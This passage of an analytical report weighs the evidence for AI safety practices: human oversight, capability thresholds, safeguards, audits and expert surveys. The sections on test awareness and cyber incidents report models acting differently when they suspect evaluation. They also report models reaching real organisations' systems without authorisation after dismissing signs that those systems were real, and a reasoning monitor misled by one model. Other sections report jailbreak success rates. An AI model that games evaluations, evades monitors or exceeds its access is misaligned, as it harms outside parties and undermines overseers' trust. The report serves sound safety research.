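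Experiments on accuracy cannot refute these reasons, but the reasons require more than a signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a requirement called tracing, under which a system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A programmer who approves code without understanding it may be formally responsible for the result but does not meet this requirement. Similarly, a hearing is worth little if the official always follows the algorithm.

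Oversight can even weaken accountability by directing blame at the wrong people. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the officers' investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

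The reason an institution gives for human oversight matters. The European Commission called human oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety". That is partly a claim about preventing harm, which an appeal to dignity cannot support. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is now often used to reassure people without any evidence of what the human achieves.

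### What the agreement was worth

Experiments give much less reason to rely on a human reviewer as a safeguard than Green's 41 documents would suggest, at least in the usual arrangement where a person sees the AI's answer and then approves or rejects it. The documents' agreement was already weak evidence, because nearly half of them came mostly from one lineage, and because a body that values dignity or accountability would recommend oversight whether or not it reduced errors.

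The documents also agreed on the phrase "human oversight", which covers both good and bad arrangements. It applies both to an expert who reads a scan before seeing the AI's opinion and to a clerk who approves 500 decisions a day. The experiments, unlike the number of documents that recommend oversight, help us tell which is more likely to catch a mistake.

A guideline is more useful when its drafters have looked at the experiments. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies cite the study by Dratsch and colleagues and note that recent research calls into question whether a doctor and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. A hospital would learn more about the risks of relying on human review from this statement than from another twenty laws modelled on the GDPR.

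This one case doesn't show that agreement among guidelines is generally misleading. Human oversight depends on sustained attention, which people are known to be bad at, but other practices, such as encrypting a model's weights, do not. Researchers have also studied oversight partly because they doubted it, as with medical reversals. To estimate how often agreement is misleading, researchers would have to choose a sample of common practices before knowing how well any of them worked, and then test them all.

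## What has been tested in frontier developers' shared practices

Nobody has tested frontier developers' shared practices this systematically, but expert panels have reviewed the existing evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (November 2025) wrote that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. They attributed this uncertainty partly to the speed of development, which makes it difficult to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

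The full report followed in February 2026 and reached much the same conclusion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They also think it is too early to say how recent laws, such as California's transparency requirements for frontier developers, will affect actual harm.

In July 2026, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly looked at governance more broadly. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some come with no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. The panel calls the evidence that these instruments work "thin" and plans a separate brief on it. In announcing the report, the United Nations (2026) also relayed the panel's warning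 that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. That warning is about speed, and it could be true even if each safeguard does some good.

These three assessments are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first two and co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other panel members were senior advisers to the February report, and the panel cites that report when it calls current instruments insufficient. The overlap matters less here than it would if the assessments were recommending a practice, because anyone who knew of a good study showing that one of these practices had reduced harm could easily refute the claim by citing it.

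A lack of evidence on whether the practices reduce harm does not show that they fail. Developers expect each practice to reduce harm through several steps, and researchers have tested some of them.

### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone do something very dangerous, such as make a biological weapon. If the result reaches a threshold set in advance, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. This prevents harm only if the test reflects the help a real person would get, the developer acts on the result, any safeguards work, and somebody would otherwise have used the model to do harm.

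Developers do sometimes act on test results. Bengio and colleagues' November update reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people create biological weapons. So the thresholds changed what companies did, at least in these cases, even though the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous in this way.

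It is less clear that the tests reflect how much models help people in practice. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that the model answers by itself. Leading models now outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, but a person in a laboratory also needs practical skill and has to know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help novices in the laboratory.

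The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks that together model a virology workflow. They were given the goals but no instruction in how to reach them, had to work out which materials they needed, and could try as often as they liked. The assessors judging the results did not know which group a participant was in.

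Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Because only nine people completed the tasks, the trial cannot rule out that AI cut the completion rate by three-quarters or that it more than doubled it.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

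The participants' experience suggests why AI helped less than expected from the benchmarks. People with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have.

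A study of computer-based tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that included an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so novices often failed to get the models' best performance.

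The two studies differ in many ways, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of hands-on work. But it shows that a developer can't infer from good answers on a screen that a beginner will succeed in the lab. A threshold based on benchmarks would probably have overstated the danger from novices in mid-2025. That may be an acceptable mistake, since an unnecessary safeguard does far less harm than an epidemic.

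*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains why trials like the one by Hong and colleagues are stronger evidence than benchmarks. A benchmark scores what a model writes, whereas a trial assigns people to work with or without the model and measures what difference it makes to them. The paper also lists ways such trials can go wrong, such as people in the control group secretly using AI or the company updating the model halfway through. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasional use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

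The guidelines set a strict standard for claims of a new effect, a probability below 0.005 that chance alone would produce the result. Even the most favourable laboratory result does not meet it. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, against 62.5% of those without it, and the probability of chance alone producing that difference is 0.025. The guidelines also advise treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and people. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably better.

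A panel using GRADE would start this trial at high certainty because it was randomised, then lower the rating because so few people finished and the models are out of date. The trial is also only indirect evidence about attacks, since completing a laboratory exercise is a surrogate for causing harm. Nobody has tested whether a threshold prevented an attack. That would require knowing how many people would have attempted one with the help of an unrestricted model, and the United Nations panel describes the extent of that danger as poorly understood.

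### When models suspect a test

A test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations and to behave differently in them than on similar tasks in real use.

A good test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if some dangerous models recognise the test. Suppose a test exposes 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A clean result then has a probability of 1 if the model is safe and 0.1 if it is dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of safety. If half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, a dangerous model passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the ratio falls to about 1.8. Running the test a hundred times would add little, because a model that recognised it once would probably do so again.

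Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and are often adequate for moderate risks. But these tests cannot establish that a hidden objective is absent, which is closer to what some recent laws and guidelines call for.

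A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Anthropic found that two of its newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of one simulated scenario, but only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. It is therefore hard to know what they would have done in a real situation.

### Tests that reached the outside world

Anthropic had built that scenario because of real incidents. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber capability tests. OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure nine days earlier. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers those three cases and a fourth. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation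 with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the released versions' cyber safeguards.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents mostly as operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Testers had never tried an exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

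The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, had a similar problem. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests before resuming most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

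A medical panel would count such incidents as side effects and weigh them against the benefits of testing. They show that "test for dangerous capabilities" is an incomplete recommendation, because a developer could follow it fully and still harm a company uninvolved in the test. They are not a strong case for testing less, because Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

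### Safeguards on released models

To limit misuse of deployed models, developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use them. These safeguards prevent harm only if they stop a would-be attacker from getting useful help and the attacker fails to find equally good help elsewhere.

Researchers have mostly tested how easily people can get around the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues compiled developers' reported success rates for attacks that use specially written inputs to defeat a model's protections. The rates fell across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

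How much protection the safeguard gives depends on how many times an attacker tries. If the attempts were independent, a 50% success rate over ten attempts would mean that each one had about a 7% chance of success (1 − 0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.067). The safeguard would then stop about 93% of single attempts, which might be enough to discourage someone who is merely curious, but a determined attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.

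According to the UK government, experts at its AI Security Institute (AISI) went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a general way round a model's safety rules between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested. These results appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

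The increase is real progress and good evidence, because the testers did not work for the developers, but it is a surrogate outcome. Needing a few hours of expert work might deter most criminals, but a well-organised group could spend months. Nobody has shown how many attackers give up after an hour, or whether those who do are the dangerous ones.

Ordinary users may not need special skills to get past safeguards. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses despite the safeguards. This result is self-reported, and much of that information also has legitimate uses, so it does not show that the safeguards let through the information that matters most. But it is a reason not to judge safeguards only by how long experts take to get past them.

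A better test would randomly assign novices to use the internet alone, a model with its safeguards on, or the same model with its safeguards off. The difference between the two model groups would show how much ability the safeguards take away. Hong and colleagues compared only the internet-only group and the group with unrestricted models. They found no clear increase in completed workflows among people with the models, so safeguards had little to prevent in that trial, though there might be much more to prevent with a stronger model.

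Even a safeguard that works perfectly on one company's model might prevent little harm if the attacker can switch to another model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it beyond the developer's control, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of these models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A safeguard might therefore only delay access to a dangerous capability. A delay of some months could still be valuable if others used the time to prepare, but nobody has measured how they used it.

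Developers usually combine several safeguards to make up for the weakness of any single one. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if every attack that gets past one layer also gets past the others, the three together still miss one in ten. As with guidelines, the number of layers matters less than whether they fail for the same reasons.

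One of Anthropic's incidents involved this kind of shared failure. Afterwards, the company checked which of its protections would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and those in one of its coding products would have blocked two. But a newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the most serious incident. The model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. The check covers only three incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the protections would work against new ones.

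AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let one AI system monitor another are weakening. If so, a monitor's past success rate is a poor guide to how well it will work in future.

### Review by outsiders

Outside reviewers are supposed to notice what a company has missed or would rather not mention. For their review to work, the company must then fix the problem, either by choice or because someone forces it to, and the fix must prevent harm.

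The fourth of Anthropic's incidents shows that preparing for an outside review can uncover a problem before the review starts. The company had first searched about 141,000 records of its cyber tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation that METR had agreed to conduct, it noticed a set that the first search had missed. These records contained another incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. It might eventually have found the missing set without METR's involvement.

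The terms of METR's investigation are unusually generous. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended, METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. But Anthropic disclosed the problem on its own, then chose the reviewer and agreed to the terms voluntarily. A company with something to hide would be less likely to do any of this.

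Reviewers also find more when they have more access. Seth and Sankarapu describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to the data. Outside reviewers seldom have such access. Seth and Sankarapu compared what governance instruments seem to require with what reviewers can usually obtain, and found that reviewers could not check every kind of claim in any of the seven instruments examined most closely. This comparison depends partly on their judgement of what access is normal, though they report that the overall result holds when the doubtful cases are classified differently.

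There is less evidence that review leads to safer models. AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, and safeguards have become harder to defeat. But companies had their own reasons to improve them, and nobody has compared models that AISI reviewed with similar models it did not review. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues also point out that no standardised external audits of frontier safety frameworks exist. Two companies can therefore both claim outside review even if one gave a reviewer months of access to its records and the other gave a few days with a finished model.

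### Scoring companies on their promises

Outsiders can also assess companies by reading what they publish. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had done what it promised.

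The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, not that the company did nothing. With one exception, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the companies also barely develop models of their own, so they may have few weights to protect. The low score for weight security could therefore reflect poor security, justified secrecy or a commitment that doesn't suit some of the companies, and we cannot tell which from the public documents.

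High scores are also ambiguous, because a company that tests its models may have been doing so before it signed any commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what they changed because of their commitments, since otherwise even perfect compliance would not show that the commitments had any effect.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

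| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk management | 20% | 75% |

These scores look very different from METR's table, in which most frameworks contain most of the common elements. METR asked whether a framework has, for example, a threshold, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether it states how much risk the company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on that question, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had broken its commitment.

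The absolute scores depend heavily on the standard. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which assesses AI risk management, and took their standard from a framework that three of them had helped propose. A company that disagreed with that standard might score badly while managing its risks sensibly in another way. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is more informative, because it shows that some companies have written down commitments that most of their competitors have not.

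Stelling and colleagues state that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's actions may not match its written commitments. Wang and colleagues scored companies on published evidence that they had kept their commitments. Neither study includes data on harm, so a company could score 100% on both even if the practices it carried out did not work.

It is hard to fill this gap by checking whether companies with higher scores have fewer incidents, because the number of known incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them and whether it publishes what it finds. A company could report no incidents because it never looked for any. Anthropic, which has the highest-scoring framework, disclosed four serious incidents, one of which it found only because it was preparing its records for an outside reviewer.

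## Recommending a practice before trials exist

If developers adopted only practices shown to reduce harm, they would drop almost all of the practices in their frontier safety frameworks. They would release models without testing them for dangerous capabilities and have no conditions for stopping. Hardly anyone wants that, so guidance writers have to recommend some practices on poor evidence.

### The case against waiting

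*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can make that evidence harder to get. The paper is about binding rules, but much of its argument also applies to voluntary guidance.

The available evidence covers some risks much better than others, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the decisions that had led to this. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people, but not the subtler biases in how it describes that group.

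A disaster that has not happened yet leaves no evidence. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. The successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time.

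They also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Companies made similar arguments about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

Tobacco is a weaker precedent for acting early than the ozone layer. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so Congress already had good evidence when the doctor asked it to wait for more. The case shows that interested parties can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that governments should act without any. In the ozone case, scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it.

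Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They propose 15 process rules, including government registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections, and incident reporting.

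Some of the 15 would do more than others to show which practices work. If companies had to report incidents and document their safety practices, researchers could run case-control studies of common harms such as data leaks. They would learn much less from a rule that companies label AI-generated content.

One proposal might make later evidence worse. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, to encourage a race to the top. But a company could also protect itself by writing much the same documents as everyone else, and agreement between companies would then be even weaker evidence about what works than it is now.

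Voluntary guidance is not well suited to collecting this evidence. Casper and colleagues note that companies can mislead the public by volunteering only flattering information, and they quote legal advice telling companies not to describe dangers in writing. The companies with the most to hide will probably report the least if a guideline merely recommends incident reporting.

### What an untested practice can cost

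Some in the opposing camp doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on future AI risks. Others want to know how much AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems before they support new rules. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

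Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the affiliations don't refute the argument. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, since a requirement to report incidents is hardly a "highly committal" policy.

The most obvious worry about untested practices is that they cost money. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much cheaper to follow than substantive ones, and that the leading developers have already promised to adopt the most burdensome practices on the paper's list, such as risk assessments.

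That reply is reasonable about direct costs, but an untested practice can also displace a better one. Suppose a safety team has time for only one of two projects. An untested practice has a 10% chance of preventing $20 million of harm, an expected benefit of $2 million. Repairing a known flaw has a 90% chance of preventing $5 million of harm, an expected benefit of $4.5 million. The repair is the better choice, even if the untested practice is worth far more than it costs.

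An untested practice can also give false assurance, which can do more damage than wasted money. Alaga and colleagues warn that people may think a safety framework with a weak evidence base is more reliable than it is. An agency that trusts a human reviewer to catch an AI system's errors may approve a system it would otherwise have rejected.

### Asking experts instead

When nobody has tested a practice, researchers can ask experts whether it is a good idea. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people they considered leading experts to take a survey, and 51 replied. Of these, 25 worked at AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Respondents rated their agreement with up to 50 statements about what such companies should do, for example that they "should commission external red teams before deploying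 powerful models".

On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and 4.5% of all ratings were disagreements. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including red-teaming, third-party audits of models, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

When experts agree with nearly everything, their agreement does little to separate good practices from bad ones. Suppose that half of the 50 practices don't work. For average agreement to reach 85%, about 70% of experts would have to agree with the practices that don't work, even if every expert agreed with those that do. An expert would then be at most about 1.4 times as likely to agree with a practice that works as with one that doesn't. If nearly all 50 practices work, the experts were right to approve of them, but we can't tell this from their approval.

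Several features of the survey made agreement easy. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording contributed to the agreement. Respondents rated about 45 statements each in a median of 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement, which is enough time to report an opinion but not to weigh evidence. The survey did not ask for reasons. It also asked what companies should do, not what would reduce harm, and an expert may support a practice that takes little effort without much confidence that it reduces harm.

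Respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more than the others did. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people from civil society and 1.16 for academics. This may be partly because some statements described what those companies already did. Company respondents supported notifying a government before releasing a powerful model less than academics did (0.5 against 1.5), although the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

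*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Of the 303 experts contacted, 76 completed the survey. Depending on the kind of risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70–86% agreed for risk assessments before release, and 62–87% agreed for third-party audits.

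However, Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. These assumptions exclude many of the ways practices fail. Human review of AI decisions might also have scored well if experts had assumed that the reviewers were good at it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may have made the answers too optimistic. They add that respondents did not fully consider costs, so those who agreed that a measure would work did not necessarily support adopting it.

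The respondents probably had little outcome data. Many defended incident reporting by pointing to its success in industries such as aviation, which is a sensible argument but not a test of incident reporting in AI. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the field critically needs data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

The experts agreed less when they had to pick the ten measures that would work best together. Almost two-thirds of them included third-party audits, one of the favourites. If they had picked at random, each measure would have appeared on 37% of their lists.

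The second survey is also not an independent check on the first. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, and the UK Government's 2023 "potential menu" for 15. They cite at least one of the two for 21 measures, and both for each of the three measures discussed above. Respondents did not see the citations, but one criterion for listing a measure was that experts had previously recommended it for similar risks. At least three people answered both surveys, and one researcher, Noemi Dreksler, helped run both.

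### Newer surveys

Larger surveys have appeared since, but they mostly cover risks rather than practices. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, meaning that the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds and could change their answers.

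The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before, and again if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to about 12%, so the experts expected such efforts to help a good deal. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the efforts, so the experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers also state that they did not ask which measures would work.

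Some panel members nominated themselves, and people who are more worried about AI may be more likely to do that. The panel also overlaps with the earlier groups. At least eight of the respondents whom Uuk and colleagues name, including Stephen Casper, co-authored the Delphi study, and many of the study's co-authors served on the panel. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but three surveys of these experts are weaker evidence than three surveys of separate groups.

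A survey about specific methods might find much less agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which methods are most promising for each risk, and predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a survey of 29 European experts whose first round looked for the issues they disagreed on most. Looking for disagreement is more useful for deciding what to test, because a disagreement identifies a question that evidence could settle.

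Alaga and colleagues place expert opinion below empirical evidence. They suggest three questions for judging whether a safety framework would keep risks acceptable: does a clear causal pathway lead from its commitments to lower risk, does empirical evidence support that pathway, and do relevant experts find it credible? In their view, even a consensus would be weak evidence, because experts may be biased. Alaga's two co-authors, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, had helped to run the 2023 survey, so they had no obvious reason to play down what experts think.

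### Reasoning from how a practice works

Sometimes it is so clear how a practice works that a trial would be pointless. In 2003, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock review of parachutes in the *British Medical Journal*. They searched for randomised trials, found none, and suggested that the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one.

The joke works because people who jump from a plane without a parachute almost always die, people who use one almost always live, and we understand why. Doctors have since cited it to defend their own treatments. In 2018, Hayes and colleagues searched the papers that cited the joke and found 35 medical practices that someone had compared to a parachute. Researchers had run trials of 22 of them, which clearly showed a benefit for only six. Some of the other 13 may really be like parachutes, since nobody would run a trial of a practice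 that obvious. But the comparison usually showed only that the author was confident in the practice.

For a few AI practices, the case for acting without a trial is almost as clear as it is for parachutes. If a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills on a computer with no connection to any network, the agent can't break into another company's servers during the test. This reasoning has only one step, and engineers can check before each test that the computer is disconnected. They need to check because testers can be mistaken, as Anthropic's were when they believed that their models had no internet access.

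Capability thresholds depend on a longer chain of four steps, from a realistic test to an attack that would otherwise have happened. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41% of the time, so the chain would fail more often than not even though each step was likely to hold.

An argument can fail because one step is wrong. The case for regular password changes, for example, wrongly assumed that a thief could not easily guess the new password.

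Reasoning about why a practice should work can also fail when every step is right, because the practice has some other effect that nobody considered. In the 1950s, the paediatrician Benjamin Spock's bestselling childcare book advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, since a baby on its back might choke on vomit. The advice didn't account for the much higher risk of sudden death among babies who sleep on their fronts. Human review of AI has a similar problem, since seeing the AI's answer can make the reviewer less likely to notice what the AI missed.

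*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) supports independent audits of AI developers partly because auditors in many industries already review confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. This shows that auditing can work in other industries. But financial auditors check accounts against established rules, and AI auditors have no standard evaluation methods, as some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues pointed out. The comparison is therefore a good reason to try audits, but it gives little basis for predicting how many dangerous models they would stop.

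### Adopting a practice and relying on it

A company can have good reason to adopt a practice without good evidence that it works. The decision depends on how likely the practice is to work, how much harm it would prevent if it did, and what it costs. If that harm is ten times greater, the practice is worth trying with a tenth of the chance of working, but the greater harm does not make it more likely to work. Someone who recommends a practice because it is cheap or the danger is great has therefore not given evidence that it reduces harm.

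A company also needs less evidence to start a practice it can drop after a year, as long as it decides in advance what result would make it stop. Regular password changes were easy to stop, but organisations carried on with them because nobody was measuring whether they helped. A practice becomes harder to drop once laws, contracts and certificates require it, so the evidence for it should be better by then. There is more reason to act early when the harm a practice is meant to prevent would be irreversible, because waiting for evidence could mean waiting until the harm has happened.

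High stakes can justify acting on weak evidence, but they can also make relying on it more dangerous. Suppose a safeguard has a 50% chance of working. If a developer is going to release a dangerous model anyway, adding the safeguard is clearly worthwhile unless it is very expensive. But if the developer releases the model only because it has the safeguard, there is a 50% chance that the safeguard will fail and leave the public exposed to a dangerous model that would otherwise not have been released.

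Under frontier safety frameworks, a developer that adds the required safeguards may release a model that it would otherwise have held back. Expert agreement and a plausible mechanism may be enough to justify adding a safeguard, but they are not enough to justify that release.

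## How to trace a recommended practice back to its evidence

A developer that wants to rely on a safeguard, and not just adopt it, has to find out what evidence there is for it. The nine steps proposed in the table for doing this borrow from research methods for comparing texts, mapping citations and grading medical evidence, but nobody has tested whether people who follow all nine make better decisions.

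| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the practice as a testable claim | The recommendation's wording | A question with a setting, a comparator and an outcome | The question fits only one version of the practice |
| 2. Collect documents | The question | Documents that recommend the practice and comparable ones that do not | The search finds only supporters, or misses other names for the practice |
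| 3. Date and compare them | The documents, with earlier versions | A timeline of shared text, authors and citations | A later edition hides the first date, or rewording hides copying |
| 4. Follow each chain back | The timeline and citations | A root source for each document | A link no longer works, or the root is unpublished |
| 5. Classify each root | The root sources | A label: outcome data, surrogate data, argument, authority or nothing found | A study of something else passes as support |
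| 6. Group documents into lineages | The timeline and roots | A few groups with a common origin | Private contact between drafters leaves no trace |
| 7. Search for studies that no document cites | The question from step 1 | More studies, especially contrary ones | Disappointing results were never published |
| 8. Rate certainty, then strength | All the studies | A rating for each outcome, then a recommendation | High stakes inflate the certainty rating |
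| 9. Revise confidence by lineage | The lineages and ratings | A new probability that the practice works | The same evidence counts twice |

Step 7 starts from the question instead of the documents because otherwise drafters who cite only favourable studies would determine what the search finds.

Red-teaming is a good example to trace because governments, standards bodies and companies all recommend it. The illustrative trace below covers six prominent documents that all mention red-teaming, so it can't show how many comparable documents leave it out. Someone else might also rate the evidence differently.

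### Turning the advice into a question

The term "red-teaming", for an organised attempt to make a system fail, is older than generative AI. The US military used it in the 1960s for teams that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security experts use it for modelling an attacker (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*).

The term "red-teaming" covers more than one practice. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice uses it for both evaluating a model and checking a company's network and physical security. A company could do the second well without doing the first at all. Red-teaming of models also varies widely. Among the cases Feffer and colleagues studied, some testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies kept testing for six or seven months.

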